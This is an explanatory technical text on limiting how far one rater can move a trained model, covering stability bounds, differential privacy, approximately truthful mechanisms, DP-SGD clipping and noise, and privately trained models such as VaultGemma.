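Tournesol, a nonprofit platform that recommends YouTube videos, gives its contributors a more direct effect. Volunteers compare videos, and the platform calculates scores from their comparisons without staff approving each result. Since anyone with an email address can join, giving every account an equal vote would reward people who open many. Tournesol instead bases voting rights on how much it trusts that each account belongs to a distinct person. An account earns more trust if its email address comes from a trusted institution or if other members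 vouch for it. Less trusted accounts still get some weight, but the platform limits how far their combined weight can exceed what their trust levels justify, relative to the trusted accounts. A private comparison counts for half as much as a public one. Tournesol's aggregation rule separately limits how far one contributor can move a video's score.

These voting rights reduce the influence of fake accounts, but they give less weight to real people who have no recognised email address and know nobody on the platform. Tournesol's team chooses the trusted institutions and the formula, so it holds power that the voting rights don't cap.

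The comparison with elections is weakest on who gets a vote. Alabama had a defined population, so the Court could compare each person's representation with everyone else's. A chatbot's users may live in any country, and its answers also affect people who never use it. Collective Constitutional AI gave votes only to Americans, so a user in Kenya had no influence, however equal the participants were. The participants also could not replace the people at Anthropic who decided how to use their votes.

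## Calculating how far one person can move a model

Once a developer has decided how much weight each contributor should have, someone still has to calculate how far that weight lets one person move the model. For an average, simple arithmetic is enough. A model trained on thousands of comparisons requires a theorem, and the available theorems establish very little about large neural networks.

### Sensitivity and uniform stability

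The sensitivity of a computed quantity is the most that replacing one contributor's input can change it, whatever the others submitted. The mean of 100 caution levels has a sensitivity of 0.01. For a list of numbers, such as a model's weights, *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) measures the change by the straight-line distance between the old list and the new one.

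A change in the weights matters only if it changes what the model does, so learning theorists often look at the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) calls a learning method uniformly stable if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any possible test example by at most a fixed amount. Replacing an example can then change the loss by at most twice that amount. This limit holds for every training set and every replacement, so it applies even if a contributor submits the most effective false example.

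### A bound for regularised convex learning

Suppose a reward model scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Training finds the weights w that minimise

J(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The last term is called regularisation, and it penalises large weights. Assume that every loss is smooth and convex, which means bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, and that its slope never exceeds G. With the usual preference formula, G is at most 1 if the features of the two responses differ by a distance of at most 1.

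Suppose a contributor replaces one example, which turns J into J′. Then J′ − J is the new example's loss minus the old example's loss, divided by n. Each loss has a slope of at most G, so the slope of J′ − J is at most 2G/n everywhere.

Let w minimise J and w′ minimise J′. The penalty makes J curve upwards by at least λ in every direction, so at w′ the slope of J is at least λ‖w′ − w‖. But J′ is flat at w′, so the slope of J there is exactly as large as the slope of J′ − J, which is at most 2G/n. Hence

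‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 2G/(λn).

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove this bound for G = 1. With λ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, changing one example can move the weights by at most 0.002. A rater who supplied 500 of the examples can therefore move the weights by up to 1.0 by changing them one after another. With the usual preference formula, this penalty keeps the whole list of weights within about 11.8 of zero, so a rater with half a per cent of the data can move the weights by up to about a twelfth of their greatest possible length.

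A rater who can reverse verdicts but not choose the prompts or responses has half as much influence. Reversing a verdict changes the slope of its loss by at most 1 instead of 2, so the limit is 0.001 per comparison.

The bound holds only if training reaches the exact minimum and the features do not depend on the raters' data. A developer could meet the second condition by freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top of it. The bound also depends on the product λn. If the developer weakens the penalty as data accumulates, so that λ = 1/n, one example can move the weights by up to 2 however many people take part.

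### From distance moved to gain from lying

If a person's utility changes by at most K when the weights move by a distance of 1, misreporting one example gains them at most 2GK/(λn). With K = 1 and one example per person, the method is approximately truthful with γ = 0.002, without added noise. Chaudhuri and colleagues add noise to turn the same bound into differential privacy. With 1,000 weights and ε = 0.1 per example, the noise in their simplest method typically shifts the score gap between two responses by about 0.6, roughly 300 times as far as one example could.

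The value of K depends on how strongly the last step of RLHF magnifies gaps in score. Suppose a person's utility is the probability that the assistant gives one response instead of another. At an optimisation strength of β = 20, that probability can change by up to 5 per unit change in the gap between the two responses' scores, so K = 5 and γ rises to 0.01. For the rater with 500 examples, the limit is then 5, which has no effect because utility only ranges from 0 to 1.

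Raising λ to 0.1 would cut that limit to 0.5, but the stronger penalty would reduce the influence of honest reports as well as false ones. It would also keep the weights within about 3.7 of zero, so the reward model could not separate good answers from bad ones as sharply.

No finite K exists for a person whose utility jumps at a threshold. Bousquet and Elisseeff had the same problem with classifiers. If the loss only records whether a label is right or wrong, the stability constant can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only for a method that ignores its data. They instead measured the real-valued score that determines the label.

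### Stochastic gradient descent

Developers rarely compute an exact minimum. They use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which picks a training example at random, moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers that example's loss, and repeats. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) compares two runs that start from the same weights and pick examples in the same order, on datasets that differ in one example. Each step has a 1/n chance of picking the differing example, and when it does, a step of size a can push the runs apart by up to 2aG. At every other step, both runs use the same loss, and if that loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small, the distance between the runs cannot grow.

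The expected distance at the end is therefore at most 2G/n times the sum of the step sizes. For 100,000 examples, G = 1 and steps of 0.01, this limit is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. Adding the penalty with λ = 0.01 moves the runs closer together at the shared steps, so the limit stays near 0.002 however long training lasts.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so even a step on the same example can drive the two runs apart. Hardt and colleagues still get a bound if the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, because the runs stay identical until they reach the differing example, and by then the steps are usually small. But the bound depends heavily on how sharply the loss can curve. For losses between 0 and 1, with G = 1 and step sizes of 1/t, one pass over 100,000 examples gives a bound of about 0.009 if the curvature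 is at most 1, and 0.41 if it is at most 10. After ten passes at the higher curvature, the bound exceeds 3, which is too high to be useful because the loss cannot exceed 1.

Common training practices weaken the theory further. One is momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and can speed up training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) proves that momentum preserves stability for smooth convex losses, but the proof averages over randomly drawn examples, and a liar chooses a false report deliberately. The paper also describes a proof by Attia and Koren that one form of momentum can, in the worst case, make stability deteriorate exponentially with the number of steps. Storing weights as fixed-point numbers, which requires rounding, can also push two runs apart when the loss is smooth and convex, according to *Uniform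 Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026).

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) identifies a more basic obstacle for large networks. A uniform bound ignores the labels, so it must also hold when they are random. A large network can memorise random labels, and changing one of them then changes its answer on that example, so the bound can't be small. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that uniform stability cannot explain why large networks do well on new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that much recent theory uses weaker or data-dependent notions instead. Those may explain good average performance, but they don't help much with an influence cap, because contributors to a network that memorises can control its answers to their own examples.

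### Measuring influence

A developer can instead train the model once with a rater's data and once without it, then compare the two models' answers. Hardt and colleagues ran a similar test on small image and language networks. They replaced one random training example, kept the random seed fixed and recorded the distance between the two sets of weights every 100 steps. The distance grew less than proportionally to the number of steps, even where their theory allowed exponential growth, and they call their bounds pessimistic. It could grow much faster if training used the replaced example at the very start, most clearly in the image classifier AlexNet. Contributors who can choose when training uses their data may therefore have more influence than those whose data is used at random times.

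Testing 1,000 raters this way takes 1,000 extra training runs. Influence estimates avoid the retraining by using the curvature of the loss. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the minimum w, removing example i moves the weights by roughly H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(w)/n, where ∇ℓᵢ(w) is the gradient of that example's loss. In the convex case above, this is at most G/(λn), half the limit for replacing an example. It is usually much smaller, because few examples have a gradient of the maximum size that also points in the direction where the loss curves least. The estimate is less reliable for large networks, which developers seldom train to a minimum, and for raters with so many examples that removing them changes the curvature.

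Both methods measure the effect of removing a rater's actual data, which can be much smaller than the effect that rater could have by lying. In the caution example, removing one of the seventy people who want 0.2 raises the mean by about 0.002, but the same person could raise it by 0.008 by reporting 1. To measure the gain from misreporting, a developer has to insert false reports and retrain, and may not think to test the most effective lie.

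A privacy audit tests a claimed ε. The auditor trains many models, half of them with a chosen rater's data, and guesses from each finished model whether it was trained on that data. Under ε-differential privacy, the rate of correct "yes" guesses can be at most e^ε times the rate of false ones. If the auditor says yes for 40% of the models with the data and 5% of those without it, ε must be at least ln 8, or about 2.1, which would refute a claim of ε = 1. This assumes the auditor trained enough models to rule out luck. An auditor who does no better than chance hasn't confirmed the claim, because they might have succeeded with other data or a better test.

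An average measurement of influence can be misleading. Nearest-neighbour classification, for example, gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. With 100,000 examples, a formula in Bousquet and Elisseeff implies that removing one has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the label of a random case, so a developer who tested a few thousand random cases would probably find no influence. But the person who supplied that example decides the label of every case closest to it.

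### Links to overfitting and robustness

Bousquet and Elisseeff studied stability because it limits overfitting, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. Hardt and colleagues prove that, on average, this gap is at most the largest change in loss that replacing one example can cause. In the regularised example with G = 1, the average gap is therefore at most 0.002.

Differential privacy also limits overfitting. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, changing one entry changes the expected loss on any example by at most e^ε − 1, which is about 0.105 at ε = 0.1. The average gap between training loss and loss on new data therefore has the same limit. Dwork and colleagues (2015) extended this result to analysts who choose each new question after seeing earlier answers. A method can be stable without being differentially private, as the regularised method is when no noise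 is added.

These results assume that the entries are drawn independently from one population and that the new data comes from the same population. If a tenth of raters lie, the model may predict new reports well, including the false ones, and still misjudge what people want.

Privacy can also make a method robust, meaning that a limited number of arbitrary reports cannot move the result far. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) develop this link in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, and its basic form follows from the group rule. Suppose a method with ε = 0.1 per person gives a bad result on honest data with probability one in a million. If 50 people change their reports, that probability rises by a factor of at most e^5, to about 0.015%. With 100 people it is at most 2.2%, and with 140 the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. To guarantee robustness to k changed reports in this way,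 the method's failure probability on honest data must be well below e^(−εk). If the privacy guarantee includes a δ, it must also be tiny.

Robustness alone doesn't cap each person's influence. If 51 people want a caution level of 0.2 and 50 want 0.9, one person who switches sides moves the median from 0.2 to 0.9, although the median can withstand many false reports when opinion is less evenly split. But adding randomness can make a robust method private, a conversion studied in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023).

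One way to do this for the median is McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism. It assigns each of the 101 caution levels from 0.00 to 1.00 a count k, the number of people who would have to change their reports for the median to land there. It then draws a level at random, with probability proportional to e^(−εk/2). One person can change each count by at most 1, so the draw is ε-differentially private. An accuracy theorem that Pai and Roth present implies that, at ε = 0.1, there is a 99% chance of drawing a level with k no higher than about 185. Among 10,000 people, 185 is under 2%, so the private result is accurate whenever changing 2% of the reports would barely move the median.

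This conversion needs a method that withstands that many changes, and the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. For a model with 1,000 weights, each limited to 100 values, the method would have to withstand about 92,000 changed reports at the same ε. The developer would also have to calculate k for every possible model, which is feasible for 101 caution levels but not for 100^1000 combinations of weights.

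## From a privacy guarantee to a limit on the gain from lying

A developer who knows how far one contributor can move a model still has to work out what that person could gain by moving it. The limit for the regularised reward model doesn't cover people whose utility jumps at a threshold. Differential privacy covers them too, because it limits changes in the probabilities of outcomes, and expected utility is the average of utilities weighted by those probabilities.

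### The gain formula

McSherry and Talwar's result takes a few lines to prove. Hold everyone else's reports fixed, and take a contributor whose utility u(o) is never negative. Let U be their expected utility if they are honest and U′ if they lie. Lying multiplies the probability of each outcome o by at most e^ε, so

U′ = Σ u(o) · Pr[o if lying] ≤ e^ε · Σ u(o) · Pr[o if honest] = e^ε · U.

The gain U′ − U is therefore at most (e^ε − 1)U. If utility never exceeds 1, the gain is less than 2ε for any ε up to 1, which is the limit Pai and Roth give in their survey. In his lecture notes, Roth rearranges the same inequality as U ≥ e^(−ε)U′ ≥ (1 − ε)U′ ≥ U′ − ε, which lowers the limit to ε.

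Both versions apply the privacy guarantee in only one direction, and applying it in both gives a tighter limit. Let S be the set of outcomes that the lie makes more likely, with probability p under honesty and q under the lie. The gain can't exceed d = q − p, and it equals d only for someone who values every outcome in S at 1 and everything else at 0. The guarantee covers S and also its complement:

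q ≤ e^ε · p and 1 − p ≤ e^ε · (1 − q).

It follows that d is at most (e^ε − 1)p and also at most (e^ε − 1)(1 − q). Adding the two gives 2d ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − d), and solving for d gives

γ ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1. At ε = 8, a common value for trained language models, it is 0.999 and rules out almost nothing. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) proves the same formula, which appeared earlier in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). If the guarantee also has a δ, the limit becomes (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), which *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) derives from the error rates of a test for guessing which report a person made. This raises the limit by less than δ.

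No smaller limit holds for every private mechanism. A developer could ask one person to choose between two answers, pass the choice through randomised response at ε = 0.1, and then adopt the opposite of the output. An honest person would get the answer they want 47.5% of the time and a liar 52.5%, so lying gains exactly the amount in the formula.

The formula assumes that utilities range from 0 to 1. Roth warns that the multiplicative version fails if utilities can be negative, because good and bad outcomes may cancel to an expected utility of 0, and a multiple of 0 is still 0, so it can't limit a positive gain. The difference between two expected utilities is still at most the formula's value times the difference in utility between the person's best and worst outcomes. If someone would pay $1,000 to replace the worst outcome with the best, a lie is worth at most $50 to them at ε = 0.1.

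When a developer updates a model repeatedly, the ε values add up. Ten monthly updates with ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of 1, so a person who lies throughout can gain at most 0.46. Pai and Roth note that strategyproof mechanisms have no comparable rule, and that people may be able to gain by lying when a developer combines them.

### How a tiny influence can flip a decision

Pai and Roth use a holiday example to show why a small influence on other people isn't enough without randomness. Everyone goes either to the beach or to the mountains, and everyone likes company. If p is the share of the other people who choose the beach, a beach lover gets a payoff of 10p at the beach and 5(1 − p) in the mountains. A mountain lover gets 5p at the beach and 10(1 − p) in the mountains. Among 101 people, one person's choice changes anyone else's payoff by at most 0.1.

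Now suppose an organiser asks everyone for their type and sends the whole group wherever the minority prefers. With 50 beach lovers and 51 mountain lovers, they all go to the beach, and each mountain lover gets 5. If one mountain lover claims to prefer the beach, the organiser counts 51 beach lovers and 50 mountain lovers and sends everyone to the mountains, so the liar gets 10 instead of 5.

If the organiser added enough noise to the count to give ε = 0.1 before deciding, the lie could raise the probability of a mountain holiday by at most 0.05. The liar's expected gain would fall from 5 to at most 0.25. The organiser would sometimes send the group to the wrong place, but this would do the group little harm when the split is nearly even.

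### The exponential mechanism

Adding noise to a count works when there are two options. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism, which the previous section used to make a median private, handles any finite list of outcomes. The designer scores each outcome by how good it is according to the reports, then finds Δ, the most that one person's report can change any score. The mechanism draws an outcome at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε · score/(2Δ)).

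If one report changes, each score moves by at most Δ, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). An outcome's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. That sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. An outcome that scores s below the best has at most e^(−εs/(2Δ)) times the best outcome's probability. With N possible outcomes, the chance of a result that scores at least s below the best is therefore at most N·e^(−εs/(2Δ)).

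McSherry and Talwar applied the mechanism to selling digital goods, such as software that costs nothing to copy. Suppose 10,000 people might buy a program, and 6,000 of them value it at 0.50 and 4,000 at 0.90. The seller asks for their valuations and picks one price for everybody from 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. A price's score is the revenue it would bring in, and Δ is 1 because one buyer adds at most one sale at a price of at most 1.

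A price of 0.50 brings in 5,000, one of 0.49 brings in 4,900 and one of 0.90 only 3,600. At ε = 0.1, the weight of 0.49 is e^(−5) times that of 0.50, or about 0.7%, and every other price has negligible weight. The mechanism therefore picks the best price about 99.3% of the time, and the formula limits any buyer's gain from lying to 0.05. The general accuracy guarantee is looser, ensuring only that revenue is within about 184 of the best with 99% probability.

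With 100 buyers in the same proportions, the scores differ too little for the mechanism to choose well among prices. It picks 0.50 only 3% of the time and earns about 32 on average out of a possible 50. A price drawn without regard to the scores would earn 24 on average. Roth compares the exponential mechanism with the best exactly truthful auction known in 2014. That auction's shortfall in revenue grows with the square root of the number of buyers, while the exponential mechanism's grows only with the logarithm of that number, divided by ε.

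### Noise on the caution level

For a single number such as the caution level, a developer can add Laplace noise, which is centred on zero and exceeds t times its scale in magnitude with probability e^(−t). The result is ε-differentially private if the scale equals the sensitivity divided by ε.

The mean of 100 levels has a sensitivity of 0.01, so at ε = 0.1 the noise scale is 0.1. The honest mean in the running example is 0.41, and about 95% of the time the noisy level falls between 0.11 and 0.71, which is hardly better than ignoring the survey. If 10,000 people answer in the same proportions, the noise scale falls to 0.001 and the 95% range is 0.407 to 0.413.

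The noise also limits the gain of the person who cares only about getting a level below 0.41. Reporting 0 now raises the chance of such a level from 50% to 51%, so their gain falls from 1 to 0.01. The gain stays at 0.01 with 10,000 people, because the noise shrinks as fast as each person's influence. The developer can instead use the larger crowd to lower ε. At ε = 0.01, the gain drops to 0.001 and the level is still between 0.38 and 0.44 about 95% of the time.

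Without noise, the mean of 100 reports already limits the gain from lying to 0.01 for anyone whose utility changes no faster than the level. Adding noise only makes these people worse off. If someone's ideal level is exactly 0.41, the noisy level would miss it by 0.1 on average, and the general limit of 0.05 is weaker than the 0.01 limit they already had. So noise is worth adding when some contributors may care about thresholds that the developer can't foresee and enough people take part to keep the result accurate.

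### When every report is nearly optimal

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, first raised the objection, which Pai and Roth repeat, that capping influence makes every report nearly optimal. The gain formula also applies with the true and false reports swapped, so at ε = 0.1 a person gains at most 0.05 by telling the truth instead of any lie. A small outside reward can therefore determine which report a person gives.

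With 10,000 people, someone who wants a caution level of 0.2 but reports 0.9 raises the mean by 0.00007. If going from the worst to the best outcome on the scale were worth $1,000 to them, the lie would cost them 7 cents. A gift card would far outweigh that loss, and so would the effort saved by clicking at random. A mean without added noise has the same weakness, because the weakness comes from each person's small influence rather than from the noise.

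Nissim and colleagues also show that people may have a positive reason to lie. In their example, a seller of a digital good uses the exponential mechanism to choose a price of 0.5 or 1, and each buyer values the good at slightly more than one of those prices. Whatever the others do, a high-value buyer who reports the low value makes the low price a little more likely and can still buy at either price, so lying is their best strategy. With 1,000 high-value buyers at ε = 0.1, the first to lie gains less than a trillionth, but if they all lie, the price is almost certain to be 0.5 and the seller earns half of what was possible.

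This example is consistent with McSherry and Talwar's theorem, which limits the size of the gain but not its direction. But it means their accuracy guarantee, which assumes honest reports, may not describe what happens when people act on tiny advantages. Few people would bother to calculate a gain of a trillionth, but they could follow a widely shared tip such as "always say the low number" without calculating anything.

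### Giving people a reason to be honest

Nissim and colleagues' remedy is to run, with a small probability, a second mechanism whose only purpose is to penalize lying. It chooses an outcome at random, regardless of the reports, then makes each person use that outcome as if their report were true.

Suppose a developer offers two caution presets, each user can pick either, and all levels are multiples of 0.1. Most of the time, the exponential mechanism chooses the pair of presets that brings users closest to their reported ideals. But 5% of the time, the developer picks one of the ten neighbouring pairs at random, say 0.3 and 0.4, and each user must use the preset nearer to their report. For any lie, at least one of these pairs gives the liar the preset further from their true ideal, by 0.1 or more. The expected loss from lying is therefore at least 5% × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005.

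By Nissim and colleagues' theorem, honesty is strictly best if 2ε is no more than this loss, so ε can be at most 0.00025. With an ε this small, the developer would need about 1.5 million users to be 99% sure that the average distance between users and their presets is within 0.05 of the best possible. The tighter gain formula allows an ε of about 0.001, which cuts the number to roughly 380,000. Also, 5% of the time, everyone gets presets chosen without regard to what they asked for.

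The remedy also requires a way to hold each person to their report, which the developer lacks if everybody gets the same model with no settings. Nissim and colleagues list two further conditions: one person must have little effect on the score of any fixed outcome, and the number of possible outcomes can't grow too fast with the number of people. Even a small language model has far more possible sets of weights than the second condition allows, so the developer would first have to narrow the choice to a short list of models.

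A simpler reply is to make reports binding all the time. In the software auction, the seller could sell only to people whose reported value is at least the chosen price. A buyer who values the program at 0.90 and reports 0.40 would then miss a bargain worth 0.40 about 99% of the time, while the report's effect on the price is worth less than a millionth. Overstating is also risky, because it can commit a buyer to a price above their true value. Roth proves more generally that if honesty is the best response to every fixed outcome, it remains approximately the best report overall, and other reports may be much worse.

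For a shared model, the equivalent would be to give each rater the version of the assistant they rated highest. This would reward raters for reporting what they want for themselves, but it wouldn't reveal what they want for everyone else. Someone who enjoys a blunt assistant may still think the public should have a cautious one.

*The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) shows that payments can also make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful. Pai and Roth explain that when the score is the total utility people report, the mechanism's probabilities exactly maximise expected welfare plus a bonus for randomness. The designer can then use standard payments that charge each person for the loss their report causes to the others. But a developer would have to collect money from its raters, including volunteers.

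### Private mechanisms that are exactly truthful

Xiao (2011), in *Is privacy compatible with truthfulness?*, found a way to make some truthful mechanisms private while keeping them truthful. It works when people have only a few possible preferences and one person has little effect on the quantity the designer wants to maximise. Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, built on this idea with an election between two candidates. They add noise to the margin between the candidates and use the noisy margin to pick the winner.

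Once the noise is drawn, the election is a majority vote in which one candidate starts ahead. A vote can only help the candidate it names, so whatever the noise is, nobody can gain by voting for the candidate they like less. This is stronger than approximate truthfulness, and it avoids the seller's problem, in which everyone had a slight reason to lie.

Switching one vote changes the margin by two, so at ε = 0.1 the noise needs a scale of 20. (Chen and colleagues specify half that scale, which gives ε for adding or removing a vote but 2ε for switching one.) If 70 people want a caution level of 0.2 and 30 want 0.9, the minority wins about 7% of the time. With 10,000 people split the same way, this practically never happens. On average, the noise makes fewer than 1/ε voters (here, ten) lose out, however many people vote.

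Chen and colleagues also designed a private median for choosing among several options on a line. They count the reports at each level, add a random number of imaginary reports to every count and take the median. With eleven caution levels and ε = 0.1, this adds about 214 imaginary reports in total, on average. If there are only 100 real reports, the imaginary ones would typically move the median from 0.2 to about 0.4. With 10,000 real reports, the imaginary ones make up about 2% of the total, and the median stays at 0.2.

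Exact truthfulness still doesn't protect against outside rewards. In the election with 70 votes against 30, a majority voter who switches sides lowers their side's chance of winning by about 0.7 percentage points. With 10,000 voters and the same split, the effect is practically zero, so almost any bribe is worth taking.

### People who also value privacy

A person may also lie because the outcome could reveal something about them. A rater who fears that an employer could infer their political views from the finished model may lie even under an exactly truthful mechanism, because they lose so little by lying.

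Chen and colleagues therefore add privacy to the utility function. They assume that an outcome does little harm to a person's privacy if it would have been about equally likely whatever that person reported. In the noisy election, a lie affects either part of a person's utility only if it changes the winner. It then makes their preferred candidate lose and can reduce the harm to their privacy by only a limited amount. If a win for the preferred candidate is worth 1 and the privacy harm from any outcome is at most 5ε, honesty is best whenever ε is 0.1 or less. This also holds in a lopsided election, because the expected privacy benefit of lying shrinks along with the chance of changing the winner.

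The developer has to keep the tally secret, because the calculation covers only what the winner's name reveals. Xiao showed that publishing all the counts, even with noise added, may reveal so much that people who value privacy no longer report honestly.

Some harms also don't grow smoothly with what others learn. Nissim and Xiao, in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, give the example of an insurer that rejects anyone whose estimated risk is above a threshold. They describe a more cautious model in which lying might spare a person harm of up to some multiple of ε, even if it doesn't change the outcome. The designer must then punish lying by more than that amount. In their pricing example, a lie costs a buyer at least 0.00005 whenever the seller draws the price at random, ignoring what buyers report. If the seller does so 5% of the time and the multiple is 5, their condition requires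 an ε below 0.00000036. At that ε, if the best price brings in 0.50 per buyer, the seller would need about two billion buyers to be 99% sure that the exponential mechanism loses no more than 5% of that revenue.

Paying people for the use of their data doesn't always solve the problem either. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) extended earlier impossibility results for truthful purchases of data from people whose valuation of privacy may have no upper limit and is itself sensitive information.

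Chen and colleagues' election argument would be hard to apply to a large language model. It requires that any change a person can cause by lying makes a noticeable difference to them. That is plausible with two candidates or eleven caution levels. But a false rating might alter a language model's weights in ways the rater would never notice when using it, so they could hide their views without being worse off.

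## Clipping and noise during training

The exponential mechanism can't choose among all the possible weights of a language model. Adding noise to the finished weights would ruin a large network, because nobody knows a useful limit on how far one contributor can move them. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) instead limits each contribution and adds noise at every step of training. This method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), is now the usual way to train neural networks with a privacy guarantee. *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (2021) applies DP-SGD directly to incentives by using it to train auctions.

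### One training step

A contributor's gradient is a list with one number per weight, each giving how steeply the loss on that person's reports rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. Suppose 100 contributors take part in a step and the developer sets a clipping level of C = 1.

The developer computes each contributor's gradient g separately and divides it by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged and one of length 10 shrinks to length 1. The developer then averages all 100 gradients. Replacing one contributor moves the average by at most 2/100 = 0.02, which happens when a gradient of length 1 is replaced by another of length 1 pointing the opposite way. Without clipping, the contributor whose gradient has length 10 could move the average by 0.2 by reversing its direction.

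Next, the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 1, each number in the average gets noise of about 0.01, which is also the most that one contributor can shift it. The noise hides one person's influence, but not that of sixty people pushing in the same direction, who can shift the number by up to 0.6.

The last task is to calculate the total privacy loss, ε. Each step adds to it, but the total is far smaller than the sum of the steps' ε values, partly because each contributor joins a given step only by chance. Abadi and colleagues give an example with σ = 4, a 1% chance of joining each step, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001. Simple addition would give a total well over 100. The best general theorem at the time gave 9.34, and their own method gave 1.26. With four times as many steps, their method gave 2.55,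 about double. As a rough rule, ε grows with the chance of joining a step and with the square root of the number of steps, and shrinks as σ grows.

### Why clipping alone does not cap the final model

Clipping limits how much a contributor can change one average, but training uses thousands of averages. If each step moves the weights by 0.1 times the average gradient, replacing one contributor can directly shift the weights by up to 0.002 per step, or up to 2 over 1,000 steps.

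The indirect effect can be much larger, because every later gradient depends on where the earlier steps left the weights. Suppose one weight determines whether an assistant is cautious or blunt, and the loss has minima at −1 (cautious) and 1 (blunt), with a maximum at 0 between them. Training starts at 0, where the other 99 gradients are zero. One contributor's clipped gradient moves the weight by 0.001 towards the blunt side. Everyone else's gradients then move it further in the same direction, and it ends up near 1. If that contributor's report had moved the weight towards the cautious side instead, it would have ended up near −1.

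Noise makes this control much weaker. With σ = 4, the noise in the first sum is typically four times as large as the contributor's push. If the first step determines which valley the weight falls into, the assistant has about a 60% chance of turning out blunt when the contributor pushes that way and a 40% chance when they push the other way. Someone who cares only about this outcome gains 0.2 by misreporting, compared with 1 without noise.

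### Clipping leaves the direction alone

A contributor whose gradient is clipped still chooses its direction. If someone's reports all praise one company and nobody else's reports mention it, each training step they join can move the average towards praise by up to 0.01, and no other reports offset the change.

A false report can also move the model more than an honest one. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* gives a comparison's gradient in reward-model training as the difference between the two responses' features, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. Under the usual preference formula, this factor is the probability the model assigned to the opposite of the reported verdict. If the model gives the honest verdict a 90% probability, the factor is 0.1 for an honest report and 0.9 for a reversed one, so the false report's gradient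 is nine times as long. When the features differ by a length of 1, clipping at C = 0.1 makes the two gradients equally long. But clipping also shortens the gradients of an honest rater with an unusual opinion, which are long for the same reason (a later section covers what honest minorities lose).

### Choosing the settings

A low clipping level can distort the average. Suppose 90 contributors have a gradient of −1 on some weight and ten have +10. The true average is +0.1, but after clipping at C = 1 it is −0.8, so the model moves the other way. That may be desirable if the ten are exaggerating but harmful if they have found a serious fault. A high clipping level avoids the distortion but adds more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. Abadi and colleagues suggest starting with C at the median length of the unclipped gradients.

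Changing C doesn't change ε, because each person's maximum influence and the noise both scale with C. Zhao and colleagues found no detectable change in accuracy on maths problems when they halved or doubled C.

More noise lowers ε but also slows learning. A larger batch helps because the developer divides the same noise by a larger number of contributors. Doubling the batch halves the noise in the average but also doubles each person's chance of joining a step, which roughly doubles ε. In Abadi and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the best batch size was roughly the square root of the number of examples. Large language models need very large batches. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy, using about 518,000 text sequences per batch. Google shortened the sequences to keep the computation manageable.

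More rounds give the model more chances to learn, but at a fixed ε they require more noise in each round. Zhao and colleagues stopped after 50 to 100 rounds for this reason.

If clipping shortens almost every gradient, C may be too low. If it shortens almost none, the developer is probably adding more noise than necessary. A loss that spikes suddenly or grows without limit suggests too much noise or steps that are too large. Google Research's *VaultGemma*, a blog post about the same model, lists this instability among the drawbacks of private training.

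When accuracy is poor, the developer can repeat the run without noise and then without clipping to see which is responsible. In comparisons of this kind by Zhao and colleagues, private training kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from ordinary training on two sets of maths problems, but only 45% on common-sense questions. These trial runs also use contributors' data, but Zhao and colleagues' ε covers only the final run, as is common in this research, so it doesn't limit any influence contributors have over which settings the developer picks.

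### Private language models

VaultGemma's developers trained it on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and reported ε = 2 with δ of about one in ten billion. When they released it, they called it the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining. Google has also privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software for this.

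The guarantee makes VaultGemma much less capable. It answers 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, answers 40%. Its developers say VaultGemma performs similarly overall to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

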